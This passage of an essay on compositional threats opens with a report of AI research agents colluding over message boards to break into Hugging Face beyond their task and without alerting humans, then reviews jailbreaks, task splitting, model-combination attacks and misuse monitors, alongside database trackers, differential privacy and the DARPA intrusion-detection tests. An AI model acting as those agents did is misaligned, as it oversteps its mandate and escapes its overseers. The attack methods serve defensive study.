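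Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset. METR searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found no more than six, none of which did.

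METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its account of their actions. The records were so long that METR had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents made errors, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had misled it. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

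### What tests of one agent could have shown

Testing a single agent could have revealed some of the tendencies behind the attack. A tester can give an agent an impossible task and see whether it stops, cheats or goes beyond its instructions. The tester can also show it a fake message board with scripted invitations from other "agents" and see whether it joins in. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI's planned remedies, which include training agents to identify a broken task and then ask for clarification or stop safely. Developers can train and test that response one agent at a time.

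Such tests could not have shown how much the group would achieve, how fast its methods would spread, or how agents would behave once they treated each other's approval as permission. Small tests also miss rare behaviour. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start a message board. A test of 100 separate agents has only about a 10% chance of including such an agent. A run of 20,000 would include about 20, and a single board is enough if the other agents join it.

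In this case the behaviour was not so rare. METR found that the agents had used several message boards, and OpenAI writes in its technical report that agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May. The monitoring was also inadequate, as well as the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that it failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, so OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later.

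Under DeepMind's division, the attack fits misalignment, since the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. It was not misuse, because nobody had asked for it. Whether it was also a structural failure depends on what counts as one system. Correcting the aims of one agent out of 1,200 would have changed very little, but correcting the research model that ran about 95% of the attackers might have prevented the incident. A software store that kept its users apart might also have prevented it. DeepMind's insider defenses were therefore relevant, but only if the developer planned for insiders who cooperate with each other.

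The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* emphasises the group, arguing that agents became more capable by using attack methods that others had shared. The foundation also published the report by Hammond and colleagues, so it already had an interest in this interpretation. But OpenAI's remedies also include "multi-agent alignment", one of the areas on which the company says the incident sharpened its focus. Hammond and colleagues had described the danger about a year and a half earlier.

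## Threats made of steps that look harmless one at a time

OpenAI's agents spread one attack over about 700 participants. People can divide up an attack too, and discussions of AI security often run together five ways of doing it:

- In multi-turn misuse, one person leads an AI system toward a harmful answer over several exchanges in the same conversation.
- In task splitting, a person asks for pieces of a harmful task in separate requests, each of which has innocent uses, and puts the answers together elsewhere.
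- In model combination, a person gives different parts of the task to different AI systems, such as a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't.
- In flaw chaining, an attacker uses several software flaws in sequence because none of them is enough alone. An attacker facing address randomisation, for example, may need one flaw to reveal an address and another to make the program jump there.
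- In cooperation, several attackers each do part of the work and share the results.

One attack can involve all five, but they need different defenses. Chained flaws are the simplest to defend against in principle, because the software's maker would want to repair each flaw anyway, and repairing one breaks the chain. Repair doesn't work against innocent questions, which contain no defect.

Multi-turn jailbreaks are easy to confuse with task splitting, but *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) separates them by what the attacker gets from the model. A multi-turn jailbreak escalates gradually until the model gives a forbidden answer, which a filter on the model's answers has a chance to block. When an attacker splits a task, the model may never give a forbidden answer.

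### A definition and ten salaries

A threat is compositional if every part passes the test that the defender applies to single parts, while the whole set fails the test that applies to the whole. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be two or more parts. Write $a(x) = 1$ if the defender accepts a part when judging it alone, and $A(S) = 1$ if a set of parts is acceptable together. The threat is compositional when

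$$a(x_i) = 1 \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{but} \quad A(\{x_1, \dots, x_n\}) = 0.$$

Whether a threat is compositional therefore depends on what the defender judges as a single item. A multi-turn jailbreak may be compositional for a defender who reads each of the user's messages separately, but not for one who also reads the answers and recognises the forbidden one. The test $A$ may also be one that nobody can run in practice, such as the verdict an expert would give after seeing everything the attacker had collected.

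Suppose a company lets its staff ask a database for salary totals, provided that each total covers at least five people. Someone asks for the total pay of a ten-person team and gets £412,000. They then ask for the total without the newest recruit and get £371,000. Both queries follow the rule, but together they reveal that the recruit's salary is £412,000 − £371,000 = £41,000, which violates the requirement that nobody can work out an individual's salary. Raising the minimum to nine people would not prevent this, because the second total covers nine.

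### Trackers

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed how general this problem is. Their example is a database of 12 university employees, in which Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The system refuses any query that covers fewer than two people. It also refuses any that covers more than ten, since otherwise a user could find Dodd's salary by subtracting the total for the other 11 employees from the total for all 12. But the user can still ask for the combined salaries of all five women ($90,000) and of the four who are not computer science professors ($75,000), then subtract to find that Dodd earns $15,000.

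This method needs a suitable pair of groups for each target. Denning and colleagues also described a "general tracker", one group that a user can combine with any target. In their database, the seven men can serve as the tracker. The user asks for the total for the men and Dodd, $119,000, and the total for the women, $90,000. These add up to $209,000, which counts Dodd twice and everybody else once. The user then adds the men's total to the women's to get the total for everybody, $194,000, and subtracts that from $209,000 to get Dodd's $15,000.

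If a database has $n$ records and the system refuses queries about groups smaller than $k$ or larger than $n-k$, then any group with between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members is a general tracker. Almost all databases have one, and a user can probably find one quickly by guessing. Denning and colleagues concluded that very strict limits on group size could make a database useless for statistics without protecting anyone's record.

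*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) pointed out that even sophisticated access controls did not account for the information a system had already given out. They could check whether a user was allowed to see a record, but not what the user would learn by combining a new answer with earlier ones.

*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) classifies many defenses by what the system records. Memoryless controls, such as a minimum group size, check each query on its own. Audit-based controls keep a record of earlier queries. A priori controls fix in advance which statistics the system will release, which suits a census agency publishing fixed tables but not staff who want answers to new questions.

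A crude auditing rule can make a database nearly useless. One proposal was to refuse any query that shared more than a few people with an earlier one. This defeats trackers, but after the system has released a total for the whole company, it must refuse nearly everything else. A more precise method, the "audit expert", keeps a table of everything users could calculate from past answers and detects when a new answer would reveal one person's data. In the salary example, it would allow whichever total was requested first, the ten-person or the nine-person, and refuse the other. Denning and Schlorer thought this might be practical for small databases, since the computation for each query grows with the square of the number of people. However, it did not stop users from estimating a salary.

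### Two hospitals and one patient

An audit works only if one system sees all the queries. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) examines what happens when separate organisations publish data about some of the same people. A popular safeguard at the time was k-anonymity, in which a publisher blurs details such as age and postcode until each person in the table matches at least $k-1$ others on those details.

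In their example, two hospitals in one city each publish an anonymised table of patients. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives, and that she recently visited both hospitals. She could be any of four patients in one table and any of six in the other, but AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups. The employer can therefore infer that Alice has AIDS, even though each hospital kept its promise to anonymise its data.

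Ganta and colleagues tested this on two sets of census records, covering 30,162 and 70,187 people. From each set they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately, and treated occupation as the secret. With $k = 5$, comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one set and about 60% in the other. Larger values of $k$ exposed fewer people. Two stricter successors to k-anonymity also leaked information. The tests assumed that the attacker could always tell which group a person belonged to, but for one anonymisation technique, a simple method found the right group only about 70% of the time.

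Ganta and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of k-anonymity had not meant it for independent releases. But researchers had known about trackers for more than twenty years when k-anonymity became popular, and it still defined safety as a property of one table. The unit of judgement seems to have steered the defense here. A hospital had an obvious reason to choose that unit, though, because it could check its own table and had no control over anyone else's.

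Statistical agencies still face the problem. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) warns that an agency may have to scrap a planned release because it interacts with earlier ones, even though each release carried little risk on its own.

### Why privacy losses can be budgeted

Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system publishes. The system adds random noise to its answers. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of outputs $O$,

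$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in O].$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the system would have been almost as likely to publish the same thing without that person's record.

The privacy losses from several releases add up, because probabilities multiply. Suppose a system publishes $y_1$ with a loss of $\varepsilon_1$ and $y_2$ with a loss of $\varepsilon_2$, using separate noise for each. Then

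$$\frac{P[y_1, y_2 \mid D]}{P[y_1, y_2 \mid D']} = \frac{P[y_1 \mid D]}{P[y_1 \mid D']} \cdot \frac{P[y_2 \mid D]}{P[y_2 \mid D']} \le e^{\varepsilon_1} \cdot e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}.$$

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule, that the two releases together have a privacy loss of $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. Ten releases at 0.1 each therefore have a total privacy loss of at most 1. After seeing all ten, an observer who was 50% sure that Alice was in the data could become at most about 73% sure.

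Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy lets two hospitals add their privacy losses to get a limit on what Alice's employer learns, without seeing each other's tables. Ganta and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds whatever else the employer knows.

*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total permitted privacy loss to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. Teaching material from OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, shows how to enforce such a budget. The system subtracts each query's privacy loss from the remaining budget and does not answer a query whose loss would exceed it.

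Differential privacy makes the totals less accurate. Suppose the company caps salaries at £100,000 in its calculations and uses a privacy budget of 0.5 for each of the two totals. A standard method would add noise with an average size of £100,000 ÷ 0.5 = £200,000 to each. Anyone who subtracts one total from the other now gets an answer that is wrong by about £300,000 on average, so they learn almost nothing about a salary below £100,000. The ten-person total is useless too. If the company had 10,000 employees, the same noise would shift its average salary by only about £20. Differential privacy is therefore most useful for statistics about large groups. NIST reports that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed it successfully, though a lack of standards can make it hard to use well.

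Cryptography has a counterpart called universal composability. A protocol that meets this standard stays secure when it runs alongside any other protocols, including copies of itself. Lowe's attack, in which Charlie ran two sessions at once, shows why a standard like this is needed.

### Answers that each leak a little

Glukhov and colleagues argue that AI safety is repeating the early history of data privacy. Data publishers once removed names from datasets and assumed this made them anonymous. AI developers now block direct answers to dangerous questions, but someone may be able to infer the same answer from several permitted ones.

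The paper measures how much more confident an attacker becomes in the right answer to a forbidden question. If the attacker gives that answer a probability of $p$ beforehand and $p'$ afterwards, the leakage is

$$p' \log \frac{p'}{p}.$$

If an attacker's confidence in an answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker still almost certainly doesn't know the answer.

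Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry from WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They kept only the questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. A small model played the attacker and typically had six exchanges with a larger model, while Llama Guard screened both the requests and the answers. The researchers compared task splitting with PAIR, an established jailbreak method in which the attacker keeps rewording its request.

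Splitting the biology questions leaked about twice as much as the jailbreak did. Average leakage was 0.95 against 0.43 with Mistral-7B as the attacker, and 0.59 against 0.28 with a small Llama model. Llama Guard flagged Mistral's biology exchanges less often when it split the questions (0.34 times per attack) than when it used the jailbreak (1.15 times). Splitting also leaked more in chemistry, but for Mistral the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.317). These results come from a test in which the attacker chose from given options, which is much easier than making a weapon.

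The paper then proves a limit that resembles a privacy budget. If one answer leaks at most $\varepsilon$, then $k$ answers leak at most $k\varepsilon$, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. In favourable cases that term is zero.

Keeping to the budget would make the system less useful to honest users. One defense the paper analyses returns an empty answer at random. Suppose the worst single answer leaks 0.5, the extra term is zero, and the developer wants ten answers to leak no more than 0.5 in total. Each answer may then leak only 0.05, so the system can reply to such questions only one time in ten, and honest users who ask them lose nine-tenths of the benefit. More sophisticated defenses may preserve more of that benefit, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defense that meets their limit also restricts what honest users can learn.

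AI developers have a harder problem than census agencies. Someone studying average pay doesn't need Alice's salary, so a census agency can add noise that hides it and barely changes the average. But a chemistry student and a poisoner may want exactly the same fact. The developer would also have to specify which questions are forbidden and make assumptions about what attackers already know, and differential privacy requires neither. The theorem is therefore more convincing as a reason not to expect an easy solution than as a product design.

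### Models that are safe only separately

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) study an attacker who uses models from several developers. Each developer can see only the prompts sent to its own model. At each turn, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt based on everything the models have produced so far. The attacker wins if any output meets the harmful goal within a fixed number of turns.

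In their largest experiment, the researchers tried to produce working programs with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 cases. Three versions of Claude 3 served as the strong models and almost always refused to help. Five weaker open models mostly complied but often couldn't write the program. The researchers then divided the work so that the strong model received only an ordinary programming problem.

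Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded in 43% of cases. Alone, Llama succeeded in at most about 3% and Claude in none, even when one model received both parts of the divided task. Dividing the task was therefore not enough, and the gain came from combining the two models.

That pair also had the biggest gain, from 3% to 43%. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% to 31%. In a separate test with 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral went from 11% to about 22%. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked and Claude had written the problems, but an unreliable judge is unlikely to explain a jump as large as the first. The models are now old, but Jones and colleagues found that success tended to rise as either model in a pair improved, and they expected the risk to grow.

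These results suggest that a safety framework that tests one model before its release can miss some of the risk. The danger of releasing a model depends partly on which other models people can get, and it can increase months later when another company releases a new one. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to test combinations of models, and to keep testing for as long as a model is in use. They also accept that the benefits of a capability may outweigh this risk. A model that writes good code will help people who want to misuse it, and refusing all of them would mean refusing to write code.

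### Judging a request or judging a user

A defense could instead judge all of one user's requests together. To test this, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, needed better questions than existing safety tests offered. Weak models could already answer many of those questions, so a correct answer wouldn't show whether a strong model had helped. Strong models answered most of the rest without refusing, so there was no safeguard to get around.

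The researchers had a model generate 4,800 candidate questions and filtered them in three stages. They kept the 4,042 where several strong models agreed on the answer, then the 1,227 of these that safety-trained Claude models refused, and finally the ones that weak models usually got wrong. That left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

Splitting requests into harmless-looking steps was most useful against the models that refused most. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and the best version of splitting to 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused far less, and the best jailbreaks got 88.7% of the answers right, compared with 82.0% for splitting. If developers keep making models better at refusing forbidden requests, attackers will have more reason to split those requests.

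Brown and colleagues then measured how well monitors could detect the split requests. They scored each monitor by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Monitor | Judging one request | Judging a user's history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as supplied | 0.60 | – |
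| Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Llama Guard found jailbreaks easier to detect, scoring 0.71 as supplied and 0.89 after training.

The history monitor stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and uses a language model to assess whether the user seems harmful based on them. Storing only the most recent requests works less well, because harmful ones may be far apart. The researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests.

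A history of requests helped the larger model much more than the smaller one, which gained only 0.03. That history is of little use unless the monitor can recognise how the requests fit together. Brown and colleagues also found that harmful users with enough harmless activity could still cause many false alarms in every monitor tested.

The test is harder than real monitoring in one respect, because its "harmless" requests were also fragments of questions about hazardous subjects, though ones that strong models answer, and most real requests look nothing like that. It is easier in another respect, because it assumes that the company can trace all of a person's requests to one user. Judging users instead of single requests also changes what a benchmark must contain, as it would have for the evaluators who scored intrusion detectors by session in the 1990s. Researchers have to invent or collect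 each user's full history of requests, rather than just a list of labelled prompts.

Other monitors try to stop a harmful task just before its last piece. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TurnGate, which follows a conversation and looks for the earliest answer that would complete a harmful capability. The model can still answer the questions before that, so people who ask only one or two of them may not notice the monitor. TurnGate works only when all the pieces are in a history it can read.

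### How many honest users would a block affect?

Suppose 200,000 honest people a month ask an AI service a certain chemistry question for work, school or curiosity, and twenty others ask it because they need the answer to make a poison. If the service blocks the question, it refuses 10,000 honest users for every attacker. The attackers can probably find the answer in a textbook anyway.

Now suppose that the company uses a history monitor, which catches 80% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest users. It flags 16 attackers and 2,000 honest people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags is an attacker:

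$$\frac{16}{16 + 2{,}000} \approx 0.8\%.$$

The monitor could wrongly flag only one honest user in 12,500 if half of the flagged users are to be attackers. These numbers are invented, but any rare threat presents the same difficulty. An AUC of 0.86 doesn't show whether a monitor could do this well, because the score averages over every threshold and the company has to pick one.

How the company responds to a flag therefore matters a great deal. For most harms, closing 2,000 innocent accounts to stop 16 attackers would be hard to defend. A second, more expensive check on all 2,016 flagged accounts is much more reasonable, and it could be worthwhile if the harm were a mass poisoning.

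### The privacy cost of linking requests

Sun and colleagues show that when a service cannot link an attacker's requests to one person, even an ideal monitor that reads histories may be unable to stop tasks split across requests without also refusing many honest users. A company can respond by trying to identify who sent each request, but they note that this reduces access and privacy.

The burden on users depends on how far the linking goes. Many services already store the conversations in each account, so checking them together for a few severe dangers adds relatively little intrusion, especially if the company deletes the results quickly. Linking different accounts to one person is much more invasive, because the company must demand identity documents or infer the connection from payments, devices and the timing of requests. Some people would stop asking chatbots about illnesses, debts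 and violent partners if they had to give their names, and others have no documents to show.

Defending against composition by linking histories would also create a dangerous database. A thief, or a government with a court order, could learn far more from years of one person's questions than from any single conversation. Removing the names would offer little protection, because someone could still identify a person by combining details that look harmless separately, as Alice's employer could with the hospital tables.

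The results so far don't justify checking the identity of everyone who uses a chatbot. The best monitor in Brown and colleagues' tests scored 0.86 on simulated users, and nobody knows how many real attackers it would catch. The case is stronger for checking people who want unusually dangerous help, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Those users give up privacy in return for that help, and everyone else can remain anonymous.

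Even perfect identification would not reveal a harmful task split among several people. If five friends each ask one question from their own verified accounts and then compare answers, each account's history contains only one harmless-looking request, and the company would have to know they are friends to catch them.

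## The intrusion-detection evaluations of 1998 and 1999

Network security engineers faced the problem of divided attacks long before AI companies did. An intrusion detector is a program that monitors a computer or network and alerts a human analyst when someone seems to be breaking in or misusing it. It may read network traffic, operating system logs of what programs do, or a nightly list of changed files.

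*A Database of Computer Attacks for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kendall, 1999) describes several ways to turn this data into warnings. The most common is to look for signatures, the marks of known attacks. For example, one attack of the 1990s crashed machines with an oversized "ping", a message that normally checks whether a machine is reachable. A signature system could detect this attack by flagging any ping above the maximum size. Another approach, anomaly detection, learns what normal activity looks like and reports departures from it. This can catch new attacks, but it may also flag an employee who changes their habits.

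By 1998 DARPA, the US defense research agency, was paying several groups to develop intrusion detectors but had no good way to compare them. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues say they knew of no earlier test that covered many detectors and a wide variety of attacks, measured false alarms on realistic traffic, and produced data that other researchers could share. DARPA's yearly tests of speech recognition had helped that field advance quickly, so the agency paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to run similar tests on intrusion detectors. The laboratory said it aimed to reveal weaknesses and help researchers focus on eliminating them. DARPA wanted these tests to steer research, so they are a good place to look for the influence of categories.

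### A simulated air base

The laboratory first considered recording traffic on a working military network. That would have exposed private messages, and removing everything private from the recordings proved impractical. Attacking the network to obtain examples could also have damaged it. The laboratory therefore built an imitation of a small air base, in which 11 computers simulated thousands. Programs imitated secretaries, programmers and managers by sending email, editing documents and browsing copies of real websites. Some of the emails were nonsense that matched the word patterns of about 10,000 real ones.

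Six research groups took part in 1998. They received seven weeks of recorded data with the attacks labelled, which they used to tune their detectors, and then two weeks of unlabelled data containing 120 attacks. The laboratory sorted the attacks into four categories, mostly by what the attacker wanted to achieve. Lippmann and colleagues report these results for detectors that read network traffic, in some cases together with one machine's logs:

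| Category | Attacker's aim | Attacks in the 1998 test | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Make a machine or service unusable | 43 | 65% |
| Probe | Find machines and their weak points | 17 | Almost 97% |
| User to root | Turn an ordinary account into full control | 38 | About 70% |
| Remote to local | Get into a machine without an account | 22 | Under 35% |

The categories also determined which attacks the detectors faced. Kendall, who helped develop the attacks, explains that the laboratory couldn't include every attack, so it used a taxonomy to choose a representative sample from each group. The full taxonomy recorded the privileges an attacker started with, the type of weakness they exploited, and what they gained or did as a result, but the four headline categories left out the type of weakness.

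Each category's share of the test affects a detector's overall score. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (November 2000), McHugh objected that the laboratory had used similar numbers of attacks from each category, although probes were by far the most common in practice. A detector that caught 97% of probes and 35% of remote break-ins, for example, would catch 91% of all attacks if nine in ten were probes and the rest were break-ins, but 41% if those proportions were reversed. The laboratory played down the overall score, but McHugh recalls that DARPA clearly wanted a single number for comparing systems.

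### The 1999 test

The laboratory made the second test harder by adding a Windows machine, attacks from inside the base, and more attacks that the developers had not seen. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports how 18 systems from eight groups performed against more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack.

Every system missed the same ten of the 58 attack types. Four of those ten were new, four were disguised versions of older attacks, and two were old attacks with no disguise. When allowed up to ten false alarms a day, the best systems, one from each category, detected on average 72% of the old, undisguised attacks but only 19% of the new ones.

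The disguises included spreading an attack over several sessions, hiding it among a user's normal commands, and setting it to run later. Detectors that read only network traffic did much worse on disguised user-to-root attacks, but those that read the logs of a machine running Solaris, a version of Unix, still caught them because the logs recorded what the attacker's program did.

### Attacks with the same aim and nothing else in common

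McHugh argued that the four categories described attacks from the attacker's point of view and were of little help to someone designing a detector. The denial-of-service category included attacks on a machine's network software, its mail and web services, and its table of running programs. Some slowed a network down and others crashed a machine. McHugh wrote that, to a detector, these attacks had "almost nothing in common".

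One alternative McHugh suggested was to sort attacks by the layer of network software they act on. This would split the denial-of-service category into groups that need different detectors. A detector can find an attack that uses a malformed packet by examining the packet's structure, but it can find a flood of valid packets only by counting them. A third kind of attack opens many connections and leaves them unfinished, so a detector has to track the state of each connection. Knowing an attack's group would therefore help a designer decide what the detector must measure, which the designer can't learn from a category defined only by the victim's loss of service.

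The 1999 results support McHugh on this point. Three detectors caught all 11 user-to-root attacks on the Solaris machine. On the other three machines, which ran Windows, Linux and an older Unix system, no detector caught more than 40% of the user-to-root attacks. The attacker's aim was the same on all four machines. Detection depended much more on the logs each machine kept and on whether developers knew how to read them. But the attacks also differed between machines, so the results can't separate the effect of the logs from that of the attacks.

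The laboratory soon began to describe attacks in a similar way. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, proposed listing the evidence each attack leaves and the data each detector examines. Before running a full test, researchers could compare the two lists to predict which attacks a detector would catch. A search of the network for active machines, for example, appears in network traffic but leaves little trace in a single machine's log.

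Killourhy, Maxion and Tan (2004), in *A defense-centric taxonomy based on attack manifestations*, grouped 25 attacks by the anomalies each produced in the data a defender monitors, then ran the attacks against an intrusion detector. Their categories were better than a well-known set based on the attacker's goals at predicting which attacks the detector would catch. If a detector catches some attacks from one of these categories, a defender therefore has better grounds for expecting it to catch the others.

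Part of this advantage is built in, because categories based on what a detector can observe ought to predict what it detects. The experiment still shows that the usual categories lacked information defenders needed. However, 25 attacks are a small sample, and a defender who monitors different data may need different categories. Killourhy and colleagues also tested only how well categories predict the performance of an existing detector, not whether engineers who start from those categories build better detectors.

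Their approach did not replace the older one. In *Towards a Cyber Conflict Taxonomy*, Applegate and Stavrou (2013) found that the vast majority of threat taxonomies still took the attacker's perspective, and named the 2004 taxonomy as one of the few exceptions. Continuing to use these taxonomies isn't necessarily a mistake, because an attacker's aims matter to people who have to assess damage or identify a culprit.

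### Scoring one session at a time

McHugh's other main criticism concerned the unit of judgement. In 1998 the laboratory gave each group a list of network sessions, and the group scored each one for how likely it was to be part of an attack. This suited detectors that judged sessions but was awkward for those that judged single packets or combined evidence from several sessions.

The choice of unit changes what a target for false alarms means. DARPA wanted a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and McHugh pointed out that it had to specify 0.1% of what. The 1998 test had about 66,000 ordinary sessions a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise 66 false alarms a day. If a session contained 20 packets on average, wrongly flagging 0.1% of packets would raise 1,320. An analyst might be able to check 66 alarms in a day but would have to ignore most of the 1,320.

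Sessions also caused a problem when an attack spanned several of them. McHugh thought the rules appeared to prevent a detector from going back to flag earlier sessions after the last one had revealed the attack. A developer would then have to choose between a detector that flagged every slightly suspicious session, most of them innocent, and one that waited and left the early parts of real attacks unflagged.

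The penalty for detecting an attack late depended on its category. For the two types of break-in, user to root and remote to local, the laboratory gave each attack the highest score any of its sessions received, so a detector that recognised only the last session got full credit. For probes and denial of service, the credit was the fraction of the attack's packets that the detector flagged. If a detector needed 30 packets of a 100-packet probe to recognise it, and couldn't flag those packets retroactively, it would get 0.7 of the credit. McHugh's complaint is therefore fair for probes and denial of service but much weaker for break-ins.

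A different drawback of the rule for break-ins was that it didn't reward detectors for connecting the sessions. A detector that reconstructed a whole break-in earned the same credit as one that noticed only the final step. In one 1998 attack, the attacker installed a program and scheduled it to run later, and no detector traced it back to the session where it was installed.

The laboratory dropped the list of sessions in 1999. Detectors reported only the time of each suspected attack, the target machine and a score, and an alarm during any part of an attack counted as a success. This helped detectors that recognised an attack late. But McHugh complained that the test now had no unit of judgement, since the laboratory reported false alarms per day, a figure that rises with traffic. The web page for MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* still describes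 the task as identifying "attack sessions".

One group built a detector that connected sessions, even though the main score did not reward doing so. It examined a nightly scan of the Solaris machine's files and worked backwards. It caught eight user-to-root attacks and dated the start of six to within 15 seconds, in some cases by tracing them to an earlier session in which the attacker had prepared. Two systems that used hand-written rules usually reported when the attacker gained full control, which was often much later. The laboratory published the comparison, but start times were optional and did not affect the detection score. This scoring rule may have discouraged similar work.

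Judging sessions separately also predated the DARPA tests. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, had studied the Network Security Monitor, an early detector whose design many government and commercial products later adopted. In 1997 they reported that it gave some attacks lower scores when the attacker divided them among several sessions. According to McHugh, they noted that the monitor evaluated each connection independently, which could allow an attacker to hide. The laboratory's evaluators thus inherited a unit with a known weakness. They had not overlooked it, since their tests included some divided attacks.

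### Connecting the alarms

By the time of the 1999 test, other researchers were developing alert-correlation systems, which look for connections between the alarms raised by ordinary detectors. For example, one detector might report that an outsider is searching the network for machines, another that someone has broken into machine 12, and a third that machine 12 is flooding a website with traffic. An analyst might receive these as three unrelated alarms among hundreds. A correlation system can combine them into one report because they involve the same machine and occur in a plausible order.

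Haines and colleagues acknowledged that the 1999 test had mainly served detectors of "atomic" actions, meaning single steps of an attack. Correlation systems needed recordings of complete attacks, so the laboratory made two. In the first, a novice attacker searches the air base's network, finds machines with a vulnerable service, breaks into three of them, installs software for flooding other computers, and uses it against an outside target. In the second, a stealthier attacker with the same goal breaks into one machine and launches the remaining break-ins from there.

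The laboratory labelled each recording at three levels. It described every phase in a paragraph, marked the packets and log entries that belonged to the attack, and supplied the alarms that a detector might have raised. A developer could therefore test a correlation system on those alarms without first building a detector.

This sequence runs against the claim that categories steer defenses, because here the defense led to the new test category. Researchers had already started building correlation systems when the laboratory recognised that its test didn't suit such systems. It consulted those researchers and then recorded multi-step attacks.

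A correlation system can only connect alarms that some detector has raised, which limits its use against compositional threats, whose parts are all acceptable when judged alone. The steps in the laboratory's first recording were fairly blatant, so a good detector should have raised an alarm at several of them. The recordings therefore tested whether a system could connect suspicious steps. Recognising an attack whose steps all look like ordinary work is harder and requires a system that also examines activity no detector has flagged.

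In 2011, researchers at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin published the "kill chain", a widely adopted model of a complete intrusion. In its seven stages, the attacker researches the target, prepares a weapon such as an infected document, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs software, establishes a channel for controlling that software, and acts on their objective. The attacker has to complete every stage, so the defender can stop the intrusion at any one of them. For example, a company that misses the infected document may still notice the control channel.

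The kill chain describes an intrusion from the attacker's side, as the four DARPA categories did, but it gives defenders more guidance. Analysts can use each stage to decide where to look and what to block, and they can list their defenses by stage to find gaps. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques is arranged similarly. McHugh's objection therefore applies to categories that don't indicate what a defender will see, whichever side's viewpoint they take. Lockheed Martin's kill chain came from military doctrine on selecting and striking targets, so it is not evidence that the DARPA tests or McHugh's criticism changed how people defended networks.

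### What the tests changed

The laboratory could fairly answer much of the criticism by saying that nobody had done better. McHugh agreed that this was the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation he knew of. In response to suggestions, the laboratory also supplied some training data without attacks for the second test, wrote down the base's security policy, and asked developers to explain their misses and false alarms. McHugh thought that explaining these errors was probably much more useful to developers than the scores.

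In their report on the 1999 test, Lippmann and colleagues acknowledged many of its limits. The network was simple and had no firewall, the scoring was lenient, and the traffic was light and varied little. They warned readers not to take the low false-alarm rates at face value and planned to check them on live traffic. McHugh had estimated that busier networks could produce ten to a hundred times as many false alarms per day. He also thought the laboratory should have shown that its artificial traffic set off false alarms as real traffic does, but the published reports contain no such check.

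The tests influenced how researchers spent their time. According to McHugh, several credited the programme, and especially its shared data, with much of their progress. Others complained that between a third and a half of their effort went on evaluation-related tasks that brought them little or no benefit. Lippmann and colleagues write that the 1998 results strongly influenced DARPA's goals and shifted research toward detecting new attacks.

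That shift came from comparing old attacks with new ones, a division that cut across the four categories. The gap between old and new would probably have appeared even with different categories for the attacker's aims, so changing those categories might not have affected the shift. McHugh thought that categories based on what a detector observes would have explained the results better and might have helped communicate what needed improving, but he called this "pure speculation" and suspected that the unit of judgement mattered more. He couldn't test whether regrouping the attacks would have changed the rankings, because the laboratory had not published each system's results.

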